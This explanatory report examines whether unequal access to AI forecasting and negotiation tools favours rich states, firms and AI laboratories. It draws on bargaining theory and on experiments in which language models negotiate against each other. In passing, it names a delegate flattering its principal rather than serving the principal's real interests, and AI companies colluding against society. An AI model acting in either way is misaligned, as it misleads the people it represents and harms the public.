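# Unequal Access to AI Forecasting and Negotiation Tools

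## What are these tools, and what is the worry about unequal access?

AI systems now do two kinds of work that once needed expensive specialists. Sensemaking tools help users work out what is happening, or what is likely to happen, by forecasting, playing out scenarios or sifting public information. Negotiation tools advise a party, bargain on its behalf, or mediate between the parties. Both run on the same large language models as ordinary chatbots, but with extra software around the model and often much more computing power.

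Such tools could help states, companies and AI laboratories reach agreements that they now miss, including agreements on how fast to develop AI itself. But the leading AI laboratories, rich states and large firms already have unusual wealth, power or technology, and these "incumbents" could get the tools first, or be the only ones to get the best versions. An incumbent with better foresight and a better negotiator may simply win better terms from everyone else. Some of the strongest advocates of building these tools have raised this worry.

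### Five tools

The fullest description of these tools comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) opens a series of proposals for software that would help people reason and coordinate. Forethought wrote the sketches to encourage people to build such tools, and expects some of the real products to look quite different.

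Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), in its instalment on strategic awareness, describes a forecasting system that takes plain questions such as "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That question is too vague for an answer to be marked right or wrong, so the system first proposes several sharper ones to stand in for it, such as how the best British model will rank on a named test or how much investors will put into British AI firms. It may ask the user which come closest. For each sharper question, a model specially trained for forecasting looks up reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often such things happen. It then searches for further evidence, possibly in the user's private files, and produces a probability. The aim is for these probabilities to be calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The user gets a short answer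 in ordinary language, with a warning where the sharper questions may miss what they meant.

Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. It sees good ways to improve them, because developers can score a model's forecasts against what happened and train it on the results. The systems are weaker on questions with few precedents, where past cases help least, and Forethought counts some of the most important questions among these.

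Forethought sketches a scenario simulator for exploring what would follow if a government chose differently, which a probability doesn't show. The user describes a situation and a possible move. In the mock-up, someone asks about California leaving the United States. The system fills in missing details, picks out the main actors, and steps forward through time. At each step, language models make each actor's decisions, like players in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system judges what those decisions lead to. The simulator runs the scenario hundreds of times, then identifies common outcomes and points where a small change altered the result. Its accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can check a story about 2030 until 2030. Any bias in the game master's judgement also affects every run.

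Finding out what is going on now can be just as hard. Analysts of open-source intelligence (OSINT) work out the motives behind public events from publicly available material, such as financial disclosures, organisation charts and past statements. The work is slow and therefore expensive, which is partly why large organisations and intelligence agencies often know more than the rest of society. Forethought proposes automating it with a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations, an analysis engine that would compare each news story with that database, and a summariser that would produce about a page on likely incentives and hidden circumstances. Users could also add private data, and Forethought concedes that actors with privileged information would keep a big advantage.

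A companion piece, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes the negotiation tools. The central one is the delegate, an AI agent that negotiates and agrees terms on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. The delegate reads the background documents and questions the principal until it has a working model of what the principal cares about. It then assesses the negotiation and picks a strategy. If something important comes up and the delegate cannot confidently predict the principal's view, it asks. Finally, it returns with a proposal and an analysis of how hard it would be to get more. Simple versions already work. In Anthropic's December 2025 experiment, *Project Deal*, AI models closed 186 deals over employees' belongings.

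In Forethought's design, delegates communicate through a neutral mediator. A third party that both sides trust would run it or, where the stakes are higher, it might run as transparent code under cryptographic protection. The mediator receives each side's private position, keeps it confidential, and searches for a deal that both would like. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 80 and a buyer would pay up to 100. If they negotiate directly, each conceals its limit, and they may fail to agree on a price. A mediator with both figures would immediately determine that a deal is possible.

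An AI mediator would not remove every reason to bluff. Forethought points to impossibility theorems, mathematical results implying that a party will sometimes gain by misstating its position unless the mediator gives up on many good deals. Engineers also have not yet built the security that high-stakes negotiation needs, or found a way to make a delegate serve its principal's real interests when flattery would please the principal more.

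### Why people want them for agreements over AI

The case for these tools begins with the race to build advanced AI. Every developer might prefer that all of them proceed carefully, but each has reason to hurry as long as the others do. Forethought argues that, without better coordination, competition is likely to push developers to move as fast as possible and greatly raise the risk for everyone. Forethought's earlier essay *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposed automated negotiation as a way for laboratories and nations to "find and commit to mutually desirable alternatives to racing".

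A forecasting system whose record both sides respected could bring their expectations closer together. A mediator could receive information that rival laboratories will not share with each other, such as how far along each one is and what it would want in return for slowing down. Some agreements fail even though every party would accept the terms, because none trusts the others to keep them. Forethought sketches an AI auditor for such cases. Two organisations jointly hire it and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor reads the first organisation's data, reports its conclusions to both, and says how adequate its access was. The operators then delete the auditor's copy of the data. The second organisation learns only whether the first kept its word.

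Diplomats have a more ordinary reason to be interested, which is the amount they have to read. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a panel that launched MOVE 37, a project of the Belfer Center at Harvard on AI in diplomatic negotiation. The panellists described talks with dozens of parties and thousands of documents. One of them, Gabriela Ramos, gave the example of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which required processing 55,000 public comments and mapping the positions of 193 countries. Delegations are already far from equal, because a large foreign ministry can assign a team to a job like that and a delegation of three people can't. A cheap tool that reads everything might therefore help the small delegation more than the large one.

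Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that people may be able to influence the order in which AI-driven changes happen, and that it would be good to have better tools for understanding and coordination before the most dangerous systems arrive. In the future it describes, "those who make use of the right AI systems" understand the strategic situation better than anyone can today. The paper leaves open who these people would be, and one reader's reply raised the possibility that a government with authoritarian leanings gets the tools first.

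### Why the proposers call them double-edged

These tools could cause some harms even if everyone had identical software. Confidential bargaining through trusted machines would help price-fixing cartels and coup plotters as much as it helps diplomats. Forethought lists both dangers, along with AI companies colluding against the rest of society, so it wants builders to choose their projects carefully.

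Differences in access bring a further danger. Forethought's strategic-awareness sketches, which call the tools "double-edged swords", trace it to inference compute, the computing power spent on using a trained model rather than on training it. A simulator that plays out a crisis ten thousand times uses more compute than one that plays it out a hundred times, and may find things that the smaller run misses. Forethought warns that if the tools keep improving with more spending, "the rich get richer", with the actors who can afford the strongest foresight "using it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others". The coordination sketches raise the same concern about tools for negotiation, facilitation and arbitration, which could use a lot of computing and so might by default "differentially help wealthy actors, leaving complex societal-level coordination behind".

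Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls the danger "epistemic power concentration". Whoever has the best tools "leverages their information advantage into better financial or political outcomes", and then stays ahead. The essay argues that this is likely to get worse because, as AI takes over more research and programming, a large computing budget will turn directly into better tools, and the actors able to build the best ones may be "those with deep pockets".

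Forethought is "somewhat worried" about concentration, but ranks it behind two other risks: tools that mislead people without anyone noticing, and public attachment to tools that have not earned it. Its best guess is that building the strategic-awareness tools will do more good than harm. In its sketches, Forethought says the tools are most likely to be beneficial if they are broadly distributed, but it also predicts that the main users will be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may require both time and a large computing budget. It does not resolve this tension. In the meantime, the public would mostly benefit indirectly, through forecasts inside a search engine or news articles that draw on automated analysis. Citizens would be better informed, but a small country negotiating with a large one would still lack its own adviser.

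Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI laboratory Anthropic, goes much further in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could, among other uses, serve as a "virtual Bismarck", an adviser on geopolitical strategy. He writes that if one country's military controlled such a system and no other country had its equal, the others would be "outsmarted at every turn". He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that worry him, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states with large datacentres, and AI companies. He admits that it is awkward to include AI companies when he runs one.

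Amodei is writing about the seizure of power, and in his scenario the weaker countries have nothing comparable. This is an extreme case of the worry, so it is of little help in understanding two parties whose tools differ by one model generation. Amodei also does not object to unequal access as such. He wants democracies to have the best strategic advice for defending themselves against autocracies. He thinks a lead in these tools is dangerous or useful depending on who holds it and under what limits, which many supporters of wide access would not accept.

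### Three ways to be unequal

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of unequal access to AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with considerable independence.

An availability gap exists when one party has no usable AI agent. This can happen because the law forbids agents, because no company offers one, or because the party lacks the money, the skills or a version in its own language. If a public office redesigns its services around AI agents, a citizen without one is at a disadvantage.

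A quality gap exists when both parties have agents but one agent is better. It may reason better, work faster, make fewer mistakes or have connections to more databases and software. It may also have a temperament better suited to the task, since an aggressive agent can do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues suggest that a state could sell "export versions" of its agents, with weaker planning abilities than the ones it keeps at home. A country that bought its negotiating tools from a rival would then negotiate with a weaker model than the rival's, and might not know that it was weaker.

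In a quantity gap, one party can run more agents than the other. A well-funded group could send so many agents into a public consultation that they drown out everyone else. Many agents can also try different approaches to a hard problem at the same time. Several less capable agents may even outperform a single advanced one, especially if they differ from one another. Adding identical copies soon helps very little. So a party with a weaker model can sometimes make up for the quality gap by running more agents, if it has the money and knows how to organise them.

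Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI agents differs from unequal access to earlier technologies because agents act as delegates, whereas earlier technologies were tools that people used themselves. A trader with a better spreadsheet still does the trading, but one with a hundred agents is more like an employer with a hundred staff. If the other side also has agents, the outcome may depend more on the agents than on the two people. Sharp and colleagues expect that differences in capability could lead directly to worse results for the weaker party. There is some early evidence for this from Anthropic's marketplace, where participants with weaker agents did worse without knowing it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

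The same paper also describes the opposite possibility. Cheap, widely available and capable agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers, fill in forms and negotiate for people who could never have hired a professional. Sharp and colleagues expect "broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses". Agreements between states or laboratories over advanced AI would surely be among those most valuable uses. They also concede that automated negotiation remains "largely unmeasured".

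### The worry as five claims

Put together, these warnings amount to a chain of five claims. Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

1. The best tools reach incumbents first.
2. Better tools win better terms.
3. The lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. The result damages coordination and does not merely shift money from one party to another.
5. Public or open provision could prevent it.

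Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* predicts that frontier AI companies and governments will have a big advantage in building sensemaking tools because they have access to the newest models and algorithms. It also says they should start investing soon, because so much depends on whether their decisions are well informed, so some of their head start would be deliberate. But AI companies make their money by selling access to models, and anyone with a budget can rent computing power.

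The second claim depends on which tool is in use. A mediator works for both sides and may leave each better off than without one, while a delegate, or a private forecast of what the other side will accept, helps one side. Bargaining theory gives reasons why knowing more than the other side often helps a negotiator, and some reasons why it can backfire.

How long a lead in these tools lasts depends on two opposing forces. The price of running a model of a given ability keeps falling, which helps poorer users afford tools that were recently the best available. But an actor that profits from better information can spend the profits on even better information, a feedback loop that worries Forethought. How much a lead matters also depends on how long the agreement lasts. A few months' advantage would hardly matter in a market where people trade every day, but it could matter a great deal if a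 treaty signed in those months fixed the terms for decades.

The fourth claim matters most for AI risk, but few of the warnings make it explicit. Suppose an incumbent with excellent tools takes most of the gain from a deal that would otherwise not have happened. The weaker party still gains, so coordination has improved even if the split is unfair. Coordination suffers if the weaker party refuses to negotiate because it expects to lose, or if it signs, later finds out how badly it did, and withdraws. In a market, the two parties lose a sale, but when the agreement is to slow down AI development, a state or laboratory outside the agreement can keep racing, which gives everyone inside a reason to leave.

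The fifth claim concerns the remedy. Sharp and colleagues ask whether governments should provide a public option (an agent that a public body offers to everyone alongside private ones) or subsidise private services instead. They see promise in "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful. Another remedy is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But a single government provider could lock its users in and weaken competition, and a downloaded model still needs computing power and skilled staff, of which incumbents have more. Both remedies also address the availability gap better than the other two gaps. A government can ensure that everyone has an agent, but stopping a rich party from buying a better one, or a thousand more, will be much harder.

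## How does knowing more than the other side change a bargain?

A negotiator who knows more may find a deal that nobody had seen, leaving more for everyone to share, and may also take a larger part of the total. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called these the "efficiency" and "distributional" aspects of bargaining. An insurer creates surplus when it finds that a client would prefer cash to a repaired car and that cash is also less expensive for the insurer. When a business has only one interested buyer, haggling over the price only decides how the surplus is divided. The claim that better tools win better terms is about this division, but a tool that improves one party's knowledge usually affects both the size of the surplus and who gets it.

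### What sets the split when nothing is hidden

Economists usually start with a case in which neither side has a secret. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences. He then set conditions for a fair bargain. No other deal should leave both people better off. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change their deal. Nash proved that only one outcome meets all these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two people's gains over having no deal.

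Nash's own example shows how much of bargaining is searching for a good trade. Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and have no money. Each object can stay or change hands, so there are 512 possible swaps. Under Nash's rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it twice as much as Jack does, because he has little else to offer. If the units were money, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack instead. The total gain would then rise from 17 to 18, and each would get 9.

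That equal division holds whenever the parties can pay each other in money, and it gives a simple formula:

x1 = d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2

Here x1 is what party 1 receives, S is the total that the deal produces, and d1 and d2 are the two parties' outside options. Suppose a deal produces 100, and without it party 1 would have 20 and party 2 nothing. The surplus is 80, so each party gets 40 on top of its outside option, and party 1 ends up with 60. If party 1 then finds an outside option worth 40, its share rises to 70, though the deal still produces 100. Making party 2's outside option worse would have a similar effect. Nash (1953) extended the theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* to cases in which the parties can make threats.

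Nash's solution doesn't describe the bargaining process. Ariel Rubinstein modeled one in 1982, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) calls his model canonical. Two parties take turns proposing a split of the surplus, and each rejection adds a round of delay. A discount factor, δ, measures how patient a party is. At δ = 0.9, a gain one round from now is worth 90% of the same gain today.

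The proposer needs to offer only as much as the other side would get by refusing and proposing next. Call party 1's share x when it proposes, and party 2's share y when it proposes. Then 1 − x = δ2y and 1 − y = δ1x. Solving the two equations gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover gets 0.53 of the surplus, slightly more than half because it makes the first offer. If the first mover's discount factor is 0.95 and the other side's is still 0.9, the first mover's share rises to 0.69. If the two factors are swapped, its share is only 0.34. A small difference in patience therefore changes the split a lot, even though neither side in the model ever waits. Both sides can work out how the haggling would go, so they settle on the first offer.

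Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a different reason why splits tend towards equality. Whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough.

An AI tool could change several of these quantities. A sensemaking tool might find other partners and so improve its user's outside option. A negotiation tool might find a better package and so raise S, as when Bill and Jack search through their 512 swaps. Delay may be less of a burden when software does the haggling, and a principal can also instruct an AI delegate to act patiently. Software cannot change some other advantages. A forecast cannot give a small country a second large neighbour to trade with, and a rich firm that can survive a year without a deal can still do so when both sides have the same adviser.

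Both models assume that each side knows everything relevant about the other, so neither formula includes knowledge as a variable. We have to drop that assumption to see what a private forecast of the other side's limit is worth.

### When the seller can see the buyer's limit

Suppose a seller can supply an item at no cost and makes one final offer. The buyer knows what the item is worth to them, but the seller knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. At a price p, the chance of a sale is (100 − p)/100, so the seller expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. The best price is therefore 50, at which the seller sells half the time and expects to earn 25. Buyers who accept value the item at 75 on average and so gain an average of 25, which is 12.5 when averaged over all buyers. Buyers who value the item at less than 50 don't buy it, although any positive price below their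 value would have left both sides better off.

If the seller has a tool that reveals the buyer's exact value, the seller asks for that value, or a penny less, and always makes a sale. The seller's expected gain doubles to 50 and the buyer's falls to zero. Total gains rise from 37.5 to 50, so the tool would look like a success in a study that only counted completed deals or added up the surplus. Half of the seller's extra 25 comes from sales that used to fail, and the other half is surplus the buyer used to keep.

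Less accurate tools give a more surprising result. Suppose the tool can say only whether the buyer's value is in the upper or lower half of the range, or only which quarter it is in, and the seller then sets the most profitable price for that group:

| What the seller knows about the buyer's value | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between 0 and 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
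| Which half it is in | 31.3 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Which quarter it is in | 39.1 | 10.2 | 49.2 |
| The exact figure | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The crudest tool helps both sides. When it reports a value in the lower half, the seller drops the price from 50 to 25, and some buyers who were priced out can now buy. Buyers in the upper half still pay 50. When the tool reports which quarter a value falls in, the seller can charge buyers in the top quarter 75, and buyers as a group do worse than if the tool didn't exist. So in this example, the tool harms buyers, the weaker side, only once it is good enough to estimate each buyer's limit closely, and by then there is hardly any new surplus left to create.

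The result also depends on who makes the final offer. If both sides knew the buyer's value and split the gain equally, as in Nash's solution, each would expect to gain 25. The buyer would then be twice as well off as when the value was secret. The buyer gets none of the gain only because the seller both knows the buyer's limit and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A large firm that posts its terms to thousands of small suppliers is in that position. Two governments that can each make counteroffers are usually not, though one may be closer to it than the other.

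### When the buyer cannot see what it is buying

One-sided knowledge can also hurt the party that has it. *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) describes a firm that wants to buy another company. Only the target's managers know what the company is worth under their control. To the buyer, that value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. Both sides know that the company would be worth 50% more in the buyer's hands, so a sale would always create surplus. The buyer makes one offer, and the target accepts if the offer is at least what the company is worth to it.

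A buyer who offers $60 a share loses an average of $15 a share when the owners accept, even though the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and $75 to the buyer. The owners accept only if their company is worth $60 or less to them, so the companies the buyer actually gets are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer. At any price B, the companies whose owners accept are worth an average of B/2 to them and 3B/4 to the buyer, who therefore loses a quarter of what it paid. Since every offer loses money on average, the buyer does best to offer nothing. A sale that would have created an average of $25 a share never takes place, and the target's managers get no benefit from knowing more than the buyer.

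In practice, more than 90% of subjects bid something, most of them between $50 and $75, as Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse*. Experience barely helped in a later experiment, where 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result each time, but only 5 learned to bid a dollar or less. Grosskopf, Bereby-Meyer and Bazerman, in *On the robustness of the winner's curse phenomenon*, looked for ways to help people avoid the mistake but found that it was hard to correct.

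Samuelson and Bazerman noticed that their subjects, by mistakenly offering too much, reached more agreements than rational bargainers would have. A buyer who offers $60 loses $9 on average, counting rejected offers, but the target gains $18, so together they are $9 better off than with no offer. A competent AI adviser would tell the buyer not to bid, which would save the buyer $9 but eliminate the joint gain. Samuelson and Bazerman also found that well-informed sellers failed to take full advantage of what they knew when they named the price. Ordinary bargaining may be fair partly because people are rather bad at it, and good advice could make it less fair.

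A tool that told the buyer what the company was worth would help much more than one that only gave sound bidding advice. Every sale could then go ahead, for an average gain of $25, and even if the buyer captured all of it, the target would do no worse than it does against a rational buyer who stays away. In the earlier example, the buyer lost the 12.5 it had earned from its secret. Here the target gains nothing from its secret unless the buyer makes a mistake, so it has little to lose by revealing it. The target should even want to reveal the company's value, provided the buyer has some reason to believe it. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false, for example by letting the other side look at audited books. An AI auditor of the kind that Forethought proposes would serve the same purpose for information too sensitive to hand over.

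*The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (Chen, Nguyen and Shum, 2026) shows that trade can still survive one-sided knowledge when the parties want different things. If the owner is eager to sell because of features the buyer likes, the owner's acceptance is good news for the buyer. This may sometimes be true of states or laboratories with different priorities, but two rivals who want the same lead are closer to the company example.

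### Why a mediator cannot simply ask both sides

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved one of the impossibility theorems that limit what a confidential mediator can do. They made the following assumptions:

- One seller has a single object that cannot be divided, and one buyer may pay money for it.
- Each knows their own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a known range, with every value in the range possible.
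- The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile.
- Both are neutral about risk, act strategically in their own interest, and can walk away if they expect to lose.
- Nobody outside puts money in.

Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof covers haggling, sealed bids and mediation, because a mediator who asks both parties for their values and applies a suitable rule can reproduce whatever rational parties would do under a more complicated procedure. The rule must leave a buyer with a high value at least as well off admitting it as claiming a lower one, and a seller with a low cost at least as well off admitting it as claiming a higher one. When every worthwhile trade must go ahead, these two rewards for honesty add up to more than the total gain from the trades.

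Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Trading whenever the buyer's value is higher would produce an average gain of 16.7, but by Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculation, an outsider would have to contribute a subsidy equal to that entire gain to make this possible. Without a subsidy, the best achievable rule allows trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's, which captures about 84% of the possible gains.

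In a simple bargaining game, each side writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Rational sellers ask for more than their true limit, and rational buyers offer less. A seller whose limit is 40 writes 51.7 and a buyer whose limit is 60 writes 48.3, so they miss a deal worth 20. Even so, no mediator, however intelligent, can design rules that do better on average for the ranges of values assumed here.

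Who owns the mediator matters more than how capable it is. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out what a profit-maximising broker would do if the parties could trade only through it. In the same example, the broker allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50. Half of the possible gains are lost and the broker keeps half of the rest, which leaves the buyer and seller together with a quarter. An AI company that ran the only trusted mediation service would have a similar incentive to restrict deals, even if it treated both parties exactly alike.

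Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in real negotiations, which makes it less of an obstacle. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if gaining or losing money changes their preferences enough. An earlier draft of the paper lists several proofs that the losses from private information approach zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Dividing the object can also help, according to the textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*. An agreement about how much computing power to use, or how long to delay a system, is easier to divide than a house. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that private information destroys at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

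The theorem also covers only mediators that have to rely on what the parties report. A mediator that could inspect the parties' records would rely less on their reports and could arrange deals that questioning alone could not produce. To stay neutral, though, it would need equally good access to both sides. If it could read a small country's limit accurately and a large country's only roughly, and its proposals reflected that, the small country would be in much the same position as the buyer whose value the seller could see, even if the mediator were honest.

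### When it helps to know less

Schelling thought the phrase "bargaining skill" was misleading if it implied that the more intelligent or better-resourced party does better, and argued that "weakness is often strength". His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if they do. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works even if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer.

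In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing his ideas "evidenced continually in practice" during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Governments limit their own freedom by making public promises that voters will punish them for breaking, or by sending negotiators whose authority the legislature has restricted.

Ignorance can have the same effect as a promise. A threat fails if its target doesn't receive or understand it. A party that cannot hear about the other side's final offer cannot be deterred by it from making its own. For Schelling, "genuine ignorance" may be the best protection because it is more convincing than pretending. On this reasoning, a state that obviously has no strategic simulator might be harder to coerce than one whose simulator shows exactly how much it would lose by refusing.

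A buyer can defend itself against a seller who knows its limit by committing to a price in advance. A buyer whose value is 80 could send a delegate with authority to pay 40 and no way to ask for more. If the seller can verify those instructions, it takes 40 because the alternative is no sale, and even perfect knowledge of the buyer's value doesn't help it. Fixed instructions are cheap, so this protection is available to buyers who can't afford the best model. A simple delegate might even work better than a sophisticated one that consults the buyer on important decisions, since the seller can keep pressing until it does.

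But Schelling recognised limits to his argument, and most of them favour incumbents. A commitment works only if the other side can see it and believes it. He thought the advantage went to whoever could point to many other negotiations that a concession would damage. A union that bargains with many employers can say that whatever it gives one it must give all. An employer with a single plant can't make that argument, and neither can a small country that rarely negotiates about AI when it faces a company or a great power that does so constantly. If both sides know each other's limits and both can bind themselves, the first to make a firm offer wins, so speed is also an advantage.

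Choosing the right commitment also takes knowledge. In the example above, the buyer knows that the seller's cost is zero, so a limit of 40 is safe. If the seller needed 45, the same instructions would prevent a deal worth 35. A party with a good forecast of the other side's limit can commit itself to the most favourable terms the other side will accept. Without that forecast, it has to leave a margin for error or risk getting nothing. If both parties commit to incompatible positions, they both get nothing.

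Schelling's argument therefore disproves any general rule that the better-informed side wins. Weaker parties can defend their share by making themselves unable to concede, but doing so makes the talks more likely to fail. That risk may be reasonable for a house buyer who has other houses to choose from, but it is much worse for a country that wants rival developers to slow down and will share the danger if they don't.

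## Do stronger AI models win better deals?

Bargaining theory does not guarantee that the smarter side gets more. A better AI model helps its user only if it finds better deals, holds out more effectively or exploits the other side's mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often this happens in tens of thousands of trial negotiations between language models. A much stronger model usually wins better terms. When the two models are closer in ability, the winner is harder to predict, and the model that is better at most other tasks sometimes loses.

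### A market with two grades of delegate

Most of these experiments use invented buyers and sellers, but Project Deal, whose results Anthropic published in April 2026, had real people trading their own goods. Each of 69 employees had $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegate to bargain. The delegates then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and no human approved the deals.

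Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Nobody knew which model they had. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges.

Anthropic compared how the same people did with Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They closed about two more deals with Opus. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20 (the median was $12). In one market, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and in another, Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

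The average price in the experiment was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. These averages cover different items, though, and the same-item estimate suggests that having a weaker buyer explains only $2.45 of the $5.55 difference. Anthropic acknowledges that even this estimate might be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and of Opus's deals at 4.05. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets side by side. Of the 28 who had been represented by both models, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the difference to be statistically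 significant, so the survey can't rule out a modest preference. A few dollars on a used item are also easy to overlook. A finance ministry would examine its deal more closely, but it would have no parallel market for comparison.

Some participants told their delegates to start with very low offers and bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. These instructions had little effect on prices. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After allowing for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Hard bargaining may matter more in other settings, because these were volunteers trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive.

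### How much more the stronger model takes

Laboratory experiments can compare many more models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Newer models have replaced all nine, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers also separately tested six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

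The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Zhu and colleagues also used deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested, as a baseline. Compared with those deals, weaker buyers paid about 2% more and weaker sellers received about 9.5% less. The average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect sales of expensive houses.

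The weakest delegates also made cruder mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in nearly 12% of cases. Several models paid more than the list price, often because they told the seller their budget when asked, which let the seller learn their limit without a forecasting tool. The models had been instructed to keep their budget private unless necessary.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of five models from 2025 on 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, taking an average of 47.2% of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. Buyers' shares ranged from 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, to 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs.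 It then made large enough concessions to close the deal. It also completed more of the possible deals than any other model, despite its tough opening offers.

In a third of the listings, no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When the seller was also o3, it never agreed to a loss in these cases. A weak model may accept a bad deal, which can leave whoever it represents worse off than if they hadn't negotiated at all.

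When two models negotiate, it can be hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced one side with a program that followed fixed rules, and ran 13 models through the same 1,800 price negotiations against it. Twelve of the models closed more than 90% of the possible deals, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, got 19%, worse than a simple rule that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its price limit with each offer.

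Small advantages also added up over repeated deals. In another test, Zhang and colleagues put seven models through a series of deals, and each model had to pay its running costs out of its profits. The five strongest models never went bankrupt and finished with $380 to $443 on average. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its attempts and finished with about $21.

### A newer or larger model is not always the better negotiator

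The biggest gaps in these experiments are between recent models and ones that were already old or small. Among recent models, the ranking is less predictable. In *TERMS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 took 66% of the surplus, slightly less than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 took 61%, less than two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tested older models, reports no consistent link between size and bargaining score except among Google's Gemini models.

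Liang and Xu have the most detailed evidence. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, using a top-, middle- and lowest-tier model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer can resell them for 60 but may not sell them all. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two sides bargain over the quantity and the total payment, so a poor agreement can reduce their combined profit as well as divide it unequally.

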